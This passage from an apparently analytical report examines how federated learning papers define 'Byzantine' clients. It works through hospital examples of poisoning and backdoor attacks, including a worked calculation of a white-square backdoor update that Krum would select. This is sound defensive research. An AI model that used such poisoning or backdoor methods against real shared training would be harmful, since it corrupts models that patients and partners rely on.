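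These results do not contradict the theorem about Krum. With 51 clients and 12 malicious ones, the theorem applies only if the typical error in an honest gradient is less than about a twenty-third of the true gradient's length. Real training is probably noisier than that much of the time, and the attack works by keeping its changes within the noise.

In both versions of the attack, the malicious clients make the same estimates, stay within the same kind of limit and face the same defences. They differ in which vector they choose inside that limit. A server that receives the vectors has no obvious way to tell which goal the attacker had, so it makes sense to call both kinds of client "Byzantine". Baruch and colleagues do so, writing of Byzantine participants who can "interrupt or control the learning process".

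But they also report that most earlier work on attacks and defences dealt only with attempts to prevent convergence. They found this goal "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing from it later and the server will notice. So even in 2019, most experiments tested only one kind of behaviour, although the definition covered any.

Their other terms differ from this report's. They use "data poisoning" as a synonym for backdooring, although their attackers edit the updates directly. They also use "backdoor" for an attack that makes the model mislabel one chosen image without a trigger, which is better called a targeted attack.

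### Accidents and attacks

The client with the memory fault in case 5 sends the same kind of random numbers as the attacker in case 1, and the broad meaning of "Byzantine" covers both. Baruch and colleagues say that Byzantine clients can break the protocol "innocently" (through faulty communication, numerical errors or crashed devices) or "adversarially". *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the term Byzantine failure when a client sends bad information, whether through a malfunction, a communication error or someone's intent, and Byzantine attack only when it is intentional. It calls the client a "Byzantine worker" either way. In these terms, case 5 is a Byzantine failure but not a Byzantine attack, and case 1 is both.

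It makes sense to use one word for both attacks and faults because an aggregation rule such as Krum uses only the vectors, so it gives the same result whatever caused them. In the example with seven clients, it picks 1.0 whether the two values of −10 came from an attacker or from two broken machines.

But accidents are usually milder than attacks. A computer that stalls counts as sending zero, so if nine hospitals send +1 and the tenth is silent, the plain average is 0.9, which hardly matters. Broken machines also don't coordinate, so two memory faults are very unlikely to produce the pair −65.2 and −10 that defeated the simple distance rule.

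LEGATO, the defence that Varma and colleagues propose, shows why this difference matters. The server stores the gradients each client sent in recent rounds. It blends the client's current gradient with the average of its past ones, giving the past ones more weight in the network layers where gradients fluctuate most. It then averages the blended gradients across clients, without having to work out which clients are Byzantine.

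Suppose the blend gives equal weight to past and present. The tenth hospital has been sending +1 like the others, and a fault makes it send −59 in one round. Its blended value is −29, so the server's average is −2 instead of −5, and the damage fades once the fault is gone. If an attacker instead sends −59 in every round, the past values are also −59, so blending changes nothing and the average is −5 again. Varma and colleagues found LEGATO consistently more robust than plain averaging when clients had similar data and the model had more parameters than it needed. The formula still offers little protection against a consistent attacker, so a defence that handles accidental Byzantine failures can fail against deliberate ones.

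The cause also matters after detection. The hospital in case 5 needs a new memory chip and could safely rejoin the next day. If the server permanently excluded it as an attacker, the other hospitals would lose its data for no reason.

Varma and colleagues take a broad view of causes but describe only one effect, damage to the model's overall quality. "Byzantine" can therefore be broad about causes, by including accidents as well as attacks, and separately broad about effects, by including backdoors as well as attacks that ruin the model.

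### Broad use in 2025 and 2026

Many recent authors still use the word broadly. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* defines a Byzantine attack as "a broad category of malicious or faulty behaviors". Its examples include data poisoning, model poisoning, backdoors and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many fake clients. The survey is not entirely consistent, since its abstract lists Byzantine attacks, poisoning and Sybil attacks separately.

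*FedGuard* (2025) calls the senders "Byzantine clients" in all seven attacks it tests. Two of the attacks poison the training data. In one, the clients replace some labels with wrong ones, and in the other they "inject samples with specific backdoor triggers into their local data", as in case 3. The other five change the update itself. One of these flips bits in the stored parameters, as a memory fault might.

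*FedThief* (2025) divides Byzantine attacks into data poisoning and model poisoning, and calls backdoors a "notable subclass" of data poisoning. However, it describes data poisoning as an attempt to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and then says that backdoors preserve performance on those inputs. Backdoors therefore do not fit its definition of data poisoning. Defining data poisoning only by its method would remove the contradiction.

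In the most recent of these papers, from 2026, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues list software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and deliberate manipulation as reasons clients fail. They write that "such unstructured failures are well captured by the Byzantine failure model".

The table compares these authors on the two kinds of breadth.

| Source | Accidental faults | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Included | Not mentioned, but the definition allows them |
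| Baruch and colleagues | Included | Included |
| Varma and colleagues | Included | Not discussed, only overall damage |
| *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* | Included | Included |
| *FedGuard* | Only attacks tested | Included |
| *FedThief* | Only attacks described | Included |
| Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues | Included | Not named, but poisoned data and manipulation are included |

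Other papers define "Byzantine" broadly but then use it more narrowly. *Power to the Clients* (2025) describes Byzantine clients as ones that "arbitrarily deviate from the prescribed protocol", which would cover a client that enlarges its update to plant a backdoor. Yet it treats Byzantine attacks, backdoor attacks and collusion attacks as three separate categories, and says that Byzantine attackers "typically" want to degrade the model or prevent convergence.

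### Does the broad word say too little?

One objection to the broad meaning is that it covers every kind of behaviour, so calling a client Byzantine does not identify the attack. All five cases are Byzantine, but they call for different responses. A hospital that learns one of its partners is Byzantine still does not know whether to test the model on ordinary scans, search for a trigger or send a technician.

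This complaint seems right about descriptions of attacks. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* sorts attacks into targeted, untargeted, inference and reconstruction attacks (the last two try to extract private data), without a "Byzantine" category. Each of its terms describes the attacker's goal.

The objection is weaker when "Byzantine" describes what a defence assumes, because the word then rules out hidden assumptions about the attacker's behaviour. Designers who allow for any vector do not have to guess what attackers will invent. Blanchard and colleagues published Krum a year before model replacement and two years before the attack by Baruch and colleagues, but their theorem covers the vectors used in both attacks, as long as its conditions hold. A theorem about sign flipping alone would not have covered either attack.

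Even when "Byzantine" means that a client may send any vector, the term doesn't specify what the attacker knows, and authors make different assumptions about this. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, Byzantine clients see every honest vector before they choose their own. In Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues' model, they can collude and learn from whatever the server publishes, but they cannot observe what honest clients send. They would have to estimate the honest updates, as the attackers in *A Little Is Enough* do.

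Authors who start with the broad meaning often have to narrow it before they can run an experiment. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, classify Byzantine attacks by the attacker's objective, by what the attacker knows, and by whether the attack is designed for one defence or works against many. They recognise two objectives, making the model unusable and planting a backdoor. They defend only against the first and "leave backdoor attacks as future work", although the paper's title does not mention this restriction.

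*Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), which presents a set of tools for comparing attacks and defences, divides Byzantine attacks into targeted ones, such as backdoors, and untargeted ones. Because most research on Byzantine resilience deals with untargeted attacks, the rest of the paper uses "Byzantine" to mean "untargeted Byzantine". Its formula for a Byzantine client still allows arbitrary values, so it covers backdoored updates even though the paper's narrower use of the word excludes them.

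## "Byzantine" as an attack that ruins the whole model

In 2018, a year after the word entered machine learning, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used "Byzantine" more narrowly, for attacks that "aim to prevent convergence". They contrasted these attacks with traditional data poisoning, which they said aims to change the model's performance on large parts of the input space, and with their own attack, which aims for an accurate model containing a backdoor. They cited Blanchard and colleagues for this use of "Byzantine", but in that 2017 paper a Byzantine client may send any vector and need not have a particular aim.

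The change may have come from confusing what the 2017 theorem assumes with what it proves. The theorem assumes that some clients may send anything, and proves that training still gets close to convergence. To defeat the theorem, an attacker has to stop training from converging, so it is easy to mistake this for the attacker's goal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly describe the early defences as ensuring "convergence (but not integrity)" when some participants are Byzantine. Integrity here means that the model gives no outputs planted by an attacker.

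### Where the goal comes in

Kairouz and colleagues went from capability to goal in three sentences of their 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. In the Byzantine threat model, faults in a distributed system can produce arbitrary outputs.
2. By extension, an attack is Byzantine if the attacker can make a machine produce any output.
3. "Thus, Byzantine attacks can be viewed as worst-case untargeted attacks" on those machines.

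Steps 1 and 2 describe only what the attacker can do, so the attacker's goal in step 3 doesn't follow from them.

The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let $U$ be the set of updates the attacker can send, and let $J(\Delta)$ measure how well the update $\Delta$ serves the attacker's purpose. The attacker solves

$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\Delta)\quad\text{over}\quad \Delta \in U$$

Step 2 is the claim that $U$ contains every vector. Step 3 also depends on the assumption that $J$ is the damage to the model's overall accuracy. But the worst case is undefined until someone chooses $J$. It is a useless model if $J$ is lost accuracy, but a perfectly hidden backdoor if $J$ is the attack success rate, with a requirement that ordinary accuracy stays high.

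In model replacement, an attacker who wants the shared model to become $X$ sends roughly $\frac{n}{\eta}(X-w_t)$. The same formula works for ruining the model and for planting a backdoor, and only the choice of $X$ differs. Setting $X$ to random parameters ruins the classifier, while setting it to a good classifier that labels any scan with a white square "clear" plants a backdoor.

Restricting the set $U$ of updates an untargeted attacker can choose from never increases the damage, so the worst untargeted attack is one with no restriction on $U$. Every worst-case untargeted attack is therefore Byzantine, although a Byzantine attack need not be untargeted. Kairouz and colleagues may have meant only this, since the passage is about untargeted attacks and "can be viewed as" is cautious wording. Many later authors equate the two terms without that caution.

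### Byzantine and backdoor as separate classes

By 2023, the narrow meaning had appeared in surveys. In *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023) divide malicious behaviour into Byzantine and backdoor attacks, and describe the Byzantine kind with the words "it is untargeted attack". Several papers from 2025 use the same division. In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) write that untargeted poisoning attacks are "also referred to as 'Byzantine attacks'" and that targeted ones are "also called 'Backdoor attacks'". Chen, Zhang and Huang, in a study of what happens when a server misjudges the number of bad clients, write "untargeted attacks (i.e., Byzantine attacks)".

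In 2026, Chen and colleagues linked the two classes to a standard distinction in computer security. They said that Byzantine attacks harm availability, which is whether the system works for its users, and that backdoors harm integrity. They added that participants may lose confidence in a disrupted model and withdraw, which harms the system further. A backdoor would have this effect only if somebody found it.

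Other papers, such as *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (2024), still divide Byzantine attacks into targeted and untargeted ones. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) makes the same division but then concentrates on untargeted attacks "as most Byzantine-robust studies do". This may help explain how the narrow meaning spread. If nearly every experiment with "Byzantine" clients measures a fall in accuracy, readers will tend to assume the word refers to attacks that lower accuracy.

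Some papers mix the two meanings. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) calls its defence "Byzantine-Robust" in the subtitle, but then lists Byzantine and backdoor attacks as separate threats and states "We focus on Backdoor attacks". The list uses the narrow meaning of "Byzantine", but the subtitle fits a paper about backdoor attacks only under the broad one.

In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) refer to "untargeted Byzantine attacks", which suggests that targeted ones exist too. But their abstract describes Byzantine attacks in general as malicious clients sending poisoned updates "to degrade model performance". Xiang and colleagues avoid this inconsistency in their 2023 classification by calling the untargeted goal "denial of service" or "convergence prevention", so "Byzantine" can also cover other goals.

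### Failing to converge, or converging on a bad model

Authors who define Byzantine attacks by their goal differ on what that goal is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say it is to prevent convergence, and Huang and colleagues say it is to keep the model from performing well on its main task. Ben Ghali and colleagues say the attacker wants the model to have poor accuracy on test data and to be unable to recover through further training after the attacker has left.

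An attack can achieve one of these goals without the other, because training can converge on a bad model. Kairouz and colleagues warn that arbitrary updates can lead to "convergence to sub-optimal models" or to divergence. Yue and colleagues designed an attack, Trapsetter, that leads the server to parameters that are quite close to the ones it would otherwise have found but perform much worse. In their tests, it lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than other leading attacks. An attack that lets training converge on bad parameters is not Byzantine by the 2018 definition, although Yue and colleagues study Trapsetter as a Byzantine attack.

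An attacker can also fail at both goals. In case 2, suppose that all ten hospitals have similar scans, and that the classifier gives a certain kind of tumour scan a probability $p$ of showing a tumour. Each of the nine honest hospitals contributes a gradient proportional to $p-1$, and the hospital with flipped labels contributes one proportional to $p$. Training stops changing the prediction when these cancel out:

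$$9(p-1) + p = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.9$$

Training therefore converges, and the classifier still labels the scan "tumour" because $p = 0.9$ is more than one half. In this simplified setting, the attacker has made the model less confident but hasn't changed any of its answers. With $m$ malicious hospitals out of ten, training settles at $p = 1 - m/10$, so the label would change only if more than half the hospitals were malicious. Real scans are less uniform, and the attack would probably cause some errors on borderline cases.

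Case 2 counts as Byzantine if the term is defined by the attacker's goal, which was to ruin the classifier, but not if it is defined by the result. Most authors write about the goal, which is reasonable because a failed attack is still an attack. However, the server can observe only updates and their effects, so it may be unable to determine whether a client is Byzantine in this sense.

### "Byzantine" as random updates

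A stricter definition also restricts the method of attack. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) calls a Byzantine attack "a particularly severe type of untargeted attack", in which malicious clients send randomly generated updates or "train on randomly modified data". It treats backdoors as a separate category. *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, combines this method with the goal from 2018 and says Byzantine attackers try to prevent convergence "by uploading random updates".

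*Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025) also describes Byzantine updates as typically random or the product of manipulated data, "effectively producing random updates". This is odd because the paper's title uses Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience, which has to hold for every possible vector, not just random ones.

Manipulated data can produce updates that are far from random. Suppose three of the ten hospitals are malicious and the seven honest ones each send +1 for some parameter. If the malicious hospitals send independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average is 0.7, give or take about 0.17, because the random numbers partly cancel out. If they instead flip their labels, they each send about −1 early in training, and the average is about 0.4 in each of those rounds. Flipped labels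 do more harm than noise of the same size because they all push the model the same way.

The definition also leaves out some of the most effective untargeted attacks. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* points out that rules such as Krum can detect Gaussian noise, because it usually puts the malicious updates far from the honest ones. Stronger attackers calculate their updates. One example that Yue and colleagues describe is inner product manipulation, in which the malicious clients find the average honest update $g$ and send $-\varepsilon g$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. With $m$ malicious clients out of $n$, a server that uses the plain average gets

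$$\frac{(n-m) - m\varepsilon}{n}\; g$$

This points the wrong way whenever $\varepsilon$ is greater than $(n-m)/m$. With one malicious hospital out of ten and $\varepsilon = 19$, the result is $-g$, so the model moves away from what the honest hospitals want as fast as it would otherwise have moved towards it. Nothing in this attack is random, and neither is the version of *A Little Is Enough* that prevents convergence, since all its malicious clients send the same calculated values. A definition based on randomness would exclude both attacks, although they do what the narrow meaning is supposed to describe.

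García-Márquez and colleagues also formally define an untargeted attack, but their definition is too strict. It requires the attacked model to approximate a function that gives the wrong answer for every input. A tumour classifier with two labels would still be very useful after such an attack, because the hospitals could reverse each answer to get the correct diagnosis. If the two labels are equally common, the least informative classifier is right half the time. An attack that produced this classifier would make the model useless, but it would not meet the definition.

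### Tampering with updates but not data

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on vulnerability of federated learning*, classify attacks by what the attacker tampers with and what suffers as a result. Their four types are:

- **Data to model:** changing only the data to make the model worse, for example by flipping labels.
- **Model to model:** changing updates to prevent convergence, with the "Byzantine attack" as the example.
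- **Model to data:** intercepting updates to learn about private data.
- **Composite:** changing both data and updates to control the model's behaviour, for example by planting a backdoor.

By this scheme, a Byzantine attack needs both a certain method and a certain goal. The label flipping in case 2 is not Byzantine, because the attacker changes only the data. But Huang and colleagues recognise "data-based" Byzantine attacks, and their two examples are both forms of label flipping. In symmetric flipping, each label has a fixed chance of being changed, and every wrong label is equally likely to replace it. In pair flipping, a label can change only to that of one similar class. With two labels, the two methods are identical, and case 2 is the version in which the chance is 100 per cent. The two surveys therefore classify the same attack differently, although both associate "Byzantine" with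 poor convergence.

Some of the attacks that Xie and colleagues list don't fit the definitions they give. Their table of model-to-model attacks includes added noise, flipped bits and reversed signs, all meant to inhibit convergence. It also includes free-riding, in which a client pretends to take part so that it can steal the shared model, and attacks that make a recommendation system show certain items more often. Neither aims to prevent convergence. The table of data-to-model attacks includes one that does aim to disrupt convergence, in which a client lies about how many examples it has.

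Case 3 doesn't fit any of the four types well. The attacker changes only the data, which suggests the data-to-model type, but doesn't want to make the model worse on ordinary scans. The attack is a backdoor, like the example for the composite type, but the client sends its update unaltered. Case 4 fits the composite type because the attacker both adds the white squares and multiplies the update by ten.

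### Collusion as the test

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FL-PLAS*, explain the word in several ways within two paragraphs. They first describe a Byzantine attack as one in which malicious clients "are omniscient, collude with each other, and send arbitrary vectors" to disrupt learning. They then write that in federated learning it "typically refers to an untargeted poisoning attack". Finally, they say that a backdoor attack by several attackers "falls under the category of Byzantine attacks" if the attackers collude, and they call backdoor attackers who do not collude "non-Byzantine".

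This seems to be another case of treating something the definition allows as something it requires. Blanchard and colleagues allowed Byzantine clients to know everything and to cooperate, so that the theorem would hold even against such attackers. They did not say that a client must do either to be Byzantine. If that were required, a malicious hospital acting alone could never be Byzantine, even if it sent random numbers a thousand times too large.

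The test also gives strange results for backdoors. Suppose the ninth and tenth hospitals each have a malicious employee, and both happen to download the same attack program, which uses the same white square. They have never been in contact, so their attack is not Byzantine. If they had agreed beforehand to run the program, it would be Byzantine, although the server would receive the same updates.

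Kairouz and colleagues list collusion separately from the attacker's goal. They distinguish attackers who coordinate within one round from those who took part in earlier rounds and coordinate with later participants. Collusion matters to some defences, such as the simple distance rule, which a coordinated pair of clients can defeat. It makes little difference to Zhang and colleagues which attacks are Byzantine, because they designed their defence to work whether or not the attackers collude. In that defence, each client keeps the last part of its model to itself and shares only the rest.

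### The five cases under each definition

The table applies these definitions to the five cases. For case 1, it assumes that the attacker wants to damage the model.

| What makes an attack Byzantine | Case 1: random numbers | Case 2: flipped labels | Case 3: white square | Case 4: white square, update times ten | Case 5: memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client may send anything (broad meaning) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
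| The attacker wants to make the whole model worse | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A malicious client sends random updates or trains on randomly changed data | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No |
| The attacker tampers with updates to prevent convergence | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The attack is untargeted, or is a backdoor planted by colluding clients | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Case 2 is unclear in the third row because the attacker flips every label rather than a random selection. García-Márquez and colleagues would probably still count it as Byzantine, because label flipping is the Byzantine attack they test. In the last row, cases 3 and 4 would become Byzantine if a second hospital joined the attack.

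Only case 1 is Byzantine under every definition, and only if the attacker means to harm the model. If the tenth hospital sends random numbers just to get paid without doing any training, the second and fourth rows change to "No", even though the update is the same.

Case 5 doesn't fit any definition based on a goal, because a memory fault has no goal. *FedEDAuth* (2026), which uses federated learning to detect counterfeit computer chips, includes faults anyway. It describes Byzantine attacks as ones in which "malicious or faulty clients deliberately send incorrect model updates" to destabilise or corrupt the model. A faulty client can't act deliberately, so this description combines the causes allowed by the broad meaning with a goal that only an attacker can have.

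*FedEDAuth* lists data poisoning, model poisoning and Byzantine attacks as three separate classes. Case 1 fits both of the last two, since sending random numbers tampers with an update and can destabilise the model. The classes overlap because the first two describe methods and the third describes a goal.

### Attackers who want neither damage nor a backdoor

Dividing attacks into Byzantine and backdoor attacks also leaves some out. *Power to the Clients* describes "dictator clients", which try to make the shared model learn only from their own data. The paper treats a system in which the server adds up the clients' gradients. A single dictator can take control as follows:

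1. It compares the last two versions of the shared model to work out the sum of all the gradients in the previous round.
2. It subtracts its own gradient, which leaves the total contribution of the other clients.
3. It sends an update that cancels this contribution and adds the gradient it would have computed if it had been training alone.

The other clients' latest gradients still affect the model, but the dictator removes them in the next round. The final model therefore differs from the one the dictator would have trained alone by only one round of honest gradients. The dictator needs to know only the server's learning rate, which it can estimate after one round.

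If the tenth hospital did this, the classifier would fit its patients as though the other nine hospitals had never joined. Training would converge, and the attack would use no trigger. The classifier might work badly at a children's hospital whose contribution the dictator had erased, but it could work well at hospitals whose patients resemble the dictator's. The attack is Byzantine in the broad sense but probably not in the narrow one, because the dictator's goal "is not to harm performance".

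*Power to the Clients* uses "Byzantine" inconsistently. It introduces dictators as a new "class of Byzantine clients", but later contrasts them with "traditional Byzantine or backdoor attacks". The word "traditional" suggests some awareness of the problem. The paper needs the broad meaning to describe what dictators can do and the narrow one to explain why their goal is new.

### The argument for the narrow meaning

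The best-known reason for keeping backdoors out of the Byzantine category comes from the remark by Bagdasaryan and colleagues about convergence and integrity. They do not develop it into an argument about the word, but a full version would go like this:

1. The proven guarantees for Byzantine-robust rules concern convergence.
2. A backdoor leaves convergence intact.
3. So a backdoor attack can succeed even when the guarantee holds.
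4. Attacks that the guarantee does not prevent should have a different name from those it does.
5. So backdoor attacks should not be called Byzantine.

Premise 1 is largely right. For example, Chen, Zhang and Huang prove limits on how far the server's result can be from the average honest update and on how well training converges. Neither quantity involves a trigger or the attacker's chosen label.

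Premise 2 usually holds as well. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has to work against convergence, but convergence can help one who plants a backdoor. Model replacement, for example, works best when the shared model has nearly converged, so the attacker can wait until then. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also point out that federated models keep training after they converge, so the attacker can still act.

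But premise 2 has exceptions. Suppose the honest hospitals have some tumour scans with a white square in the corner, correctly labelled "tumour". A classifier with the backdoor gets these scans wrong, so it has a higher loss on the honest hospitals' data than one without it. If training reaches the lowest possible loss on those data, the classifier will label these scans correctly and the backdoor will fail on them. A backdoor leaves convergence fully intact only when its trigger is absent from the honest data, or so rare that mistakes on it hardly affect the loss.

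With this qualification, step 3 follows. The argument then depends on premise 4, which is a claim about naming and not about machine learning.

### The attacker and the guarantee

The main objection to premise 4 is that it confuses the attacker a theorem allows with the property the theorem guarantees. A typical theorem about Byzantine clients guarantees that training still converges if at most $f$ clients send anything at all. "Byzantine" describes what those clients may send. The theorem therefore covers a client that plants a backdoor, but convergence does not rule out the backdoor.

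The paper by Chen, Zhang and Huang shows this in detail. They call a rule $A$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert A(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the vectors from the group $S$, and the number $\kappa$ is smaller for better rules. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the condition must hold for every possible group. If nine hospitals all send +1, the right-hand side is zero for that group, so the rule must return exactly +1 whatever the tenth hospital sends.

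If the honest updates differ, the right-hand side is larger and the result may move away from their average. Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that $\kappa$ cannot be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$ when the server knows the number of malicious clients. With one malicious hospital out of ten, this lower bound is 1/8. So no rule can guarantee the exact average of the honest updates when they differ, and an attacker can try to use the possible deviation for any purpose, including a backdoor.

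The definition covers every vector, so it includes both the random numbers in case 1 and the enlarged backdoor update in case 4. Chen, Zhang and Huang also let Byzantine clients upload "arbitrary vectors" in the description of their algorithm, but in their review of earlier work they equate Byzantine attacks with untargeted ones, which would exclude case 4. Their theorems are therefore more general than their review suggests.

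If a backdoor survives a Byzantine-robust rule, the client who planted it may still be Byzantine. The rule may stop only some of the harm that such a client can do, as a fire door may hold back fire for half an hour but still let smoke through.

Using the narrow meaning would also weaken the theorem. A guarantee against clients that want to prevent convergence would not cover a memory fault, or an attacker who ruined the model by accident while trying to plant a backdoor. Researchers who prove theorems need a word for clients that may do anything, and they would lose it if "Byzantine" had only the narrow meaning.

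A better argument for the narrow meaning is that a defence may have to meet different requirements for Byzantine and backdoor attacks. Ben Ghali and colleagues require their defence to block every Byzantine client in every round, because a single successful attack can ruin the model beyond recovery. Against backdoors, it only has to reduce the attack success rate significantly. Calling all malicious clients Byzantine would make these requirements harder to state.

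This shows that the goals need different names, but "untargeted" and "backdoor" already provide them. Using "Byzantine" as a synonym for "untargeted" adds nothing and can mislead readers who know its older meaning. Many researchers now use "Byzantine" for attacks that ruin the model, which would be a good reason to accept that meaning if usage had settled. However, surveys and research papers from the last few years still use both meanings.

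### A disagreement without much debate

Hardly any authors argue outright for one meaning over the other. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with a short section on how backdoor and Byzantine attacks differ, but they don't explain why anyone should prefer their definition. Kairouz and colleagues give some reasoning, signaled by their "thus", but they aren't trying to settle how others should use the word. Researchers also debate how dangerous the attacks are in practice, and Yue and colleagues cite work suggesting that the attacks' severity "may have been overstated".

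The dispute over the word therefore consists mostly of incompatible definitions. Authors tend to define it in a sentence, often citing a paper that used it differently, and then move on to their attack or defence.

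## What "Byzantine-robust" does and does not promise

The designers of a "Byzantine-robust" defence may not have shown that it stops every kind of malicious client, so a hospital that relies on the label may wrongly assume that it stops clients that plant backdoors. González and colleagues, for example, define Byzantine clients broadly and write that robust aggregation rules "preserve the integrity of the global model". But the attacks they describe for ByzFL, their software for testing such rules, are all meant to lower accuracy, and the software scores each rule by the model's accuracy. A rule could therefore get a top score in ByzFL without stopping any backdoors.

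### Three claims in one phrase

"Byzantine-robust" can stand for at least three claims:

- **Convergence:** training gets close to a point where the loss is almost flat, even if up to $f$ clients send anything at all.
- **Accuracy under attack:** the model still labels ordinary inputs well when some clients carry out certain untargeted attacks.
- **No planted behaviour:** the model has no backdoor and makes no other mistake that an attacker chose.

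If their conditions hold, theorems like the one about Krum support only the first claim, because they concern the loss on honest data, not the model's output on an image with a trigger.

Experiments support the second claim, but only for the attacks the researchers tried. ByzFL records the highest accuracy the model reached during training under each attack, then reports the lowest of these figures. Reporting the lowest is reasonable because a real attacker would choose the most damaging attack. Using the highest accuracy during training favours the defence, since a model that reached 90 per cent and then collapsed would still score 90.

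To support the third claim, researchers have to measure the attack success rate, and even a low rate is evidence only about the triggers they tested. They can also support it with a proof. *SoK* describes a defence called CRFL, which limits the size of the model's parameters, adds noise to them, and certifies that a backdoor within a certain bound cannot change a prediction. In *SoK*'s benchmark on handwritten digits, however, targeted attacks succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time against CRFL and 76.7 per cent of the time against plain averaging. The certificate can still be correct, because it doesn't apply to attacks outside its bound.

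A defence can also keep backdoors out and still fail to protect accuracy. A classifier that labels every scan "tumour" has an attack success rate of zero for the white square, but it is useless. In one *FedGuard* experiment, seven of eight clients were malicious and each used a different attack. The Bulyan rule never selected the client with the backdoor in ten rounds, but it kept selecting a client with a different attack. As a result, the model's accuracy on handwritten digits was 9.53 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This doesn't contradict Bulyan's theorem, which applies only when far more of the clients are honest.

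### A malicious update that looks honest

In the earlier example of Krum, five honest clients sent values between 0.9 and 1.2, and Krum ignored two malicious ones that sent −10. Suppose the malicious clients send 1.06 instead. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each score is again the sum of the squared distances to the three closest other values:

| Value sent | Three closest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
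| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.06 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0256 = 0.0456 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 1.0, 1.06, 1.06 | 0 + 0.0036 + 0.0036 = 0.0072 |
| 1.06 (two malicious clients) | 1.06, 1.1, 1.0 | 0 + 0.0016 + 0.0036 = 0.0052 |
| 1.1 | 1.06, 1.06, 1.0 | 0.0016 + 0.0016 + 0.01 = 0.0132 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.06, 1.06 | 0.01 + 0.0196 + 0.0196 = 0.0492 |

Krum picks 1.06, a malicious value. The average of the honest values is 1.04, so 1.06 is closer to it than the 1.0 that Krum picked before. If the aim is to stay near the honest average, this choice is not a failure.

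A value this close to the honest ones can do little harm when there is only one parameter, but with thousands of parameters, an update can be close to the honest ones overall and still completely change the output for a few inputs. For example, a very simple tumour classifier might give each of a scan's 10,000 pixels a weight, multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight and add up the results. A positive total means "tumour". The attacker wants to put a white square in a corner of the scan. The square covers 25 pixels, which are all black in ordinary scans, with a brightness of 0.

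Suppose the honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.02 in each of the other 9,975 weights. Each honest update is then at a distance of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{9975} \approx 2$ from the average. The attacker sends the honest average with 0.2 subtracted from each of the 25 corner weights. The distance of this update from the average is only $\sqrt{25 \times 0.2^2} = 1$, half that of a typical honest one.

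The change doesn't affect ordinary scans, because black pixels add nothing to the total. When the square is white (brightness 1), the total falls by $25 \times 0.2 = 5$. A tumour scan that scored 3 now scores −2, so the classifier labels it "clear".

Krum would choose this update. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 8, but between the attacker's update and an honest one it is about 5. With ten hospitals and $f = 1$, each score adds up the squared distances to the seven nearest updates, so the attacker scores about 35 and an honest hospital about 53. This depends on the attacker having a good estimate of the honest average. If the attacker started from a single honest update instead, the squared distances would be about 9, and Krum would probably pick an honest hospital.

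The coordinate-wise median would stop this attack. The nine honest hospitals leave the corner weights unchanged, so the median change is zero. Real image classifiers are harder to protect this way because they use many of the same parameters for every part of an image, so a trigger rarely depends on parameters that nothing else uses.

The general guarantee for robust rules also does not rule out such a backdoor. With one malicious client out of ten, the best possible value of $\kappa$ in the definition of robustness is 1/8. The honest updates have an average squared distance of 4 from their mean, so the guarantee allows the server's result to be up to $\sqrt{4/8} \approx 0.71$ away from that mean. Subtracting 0.14 from each corner weight would stay within this limit and lower the total by 3.5, enough to turn a score of 3 into −0.5. The attacker may not be able to achieve this against every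 rule.

### Attacks on robust rules, 2018 to 2020

Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2018 that Krum made their backdoor attack stronger. One likely reason is that Krum uses a single client's update. If it selects a malicious one, the server applies that update in full, whereas plain averaging would dilute it with honest updates. The researchers also objected that the theory behind robust rules assumes that clients have similar, unmodified data, which is not true of federated learning.

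Their finding about Krum now looks too general. In tests by Dao and colleagues, Krum kept the success rate of fixed-pattern backdoors on photographs to 5.1 per cent. But when the attackers used unusual handwritten images instead of an added pattern, the rate was 96.5 per cent with Krum and 91.6 per cent with plain averaging.

In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit. With one malicious client among the thirty in each round, a limit of 3 stopped the attack but a limit of 5 did not. Adding a little random noise at the higher limit helped without much affecting ordinary accuracy. The noise was weaker than differential privacy usually requires because it was meant to disrupt backdoors, not to hide anyone's data.

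They concluded that norm clipping may be a valid defence against "current backdoor attacks". They left open whether an attacker could do better by searching directly for the most harmful update within the norm limit, or by planning over several rounds.

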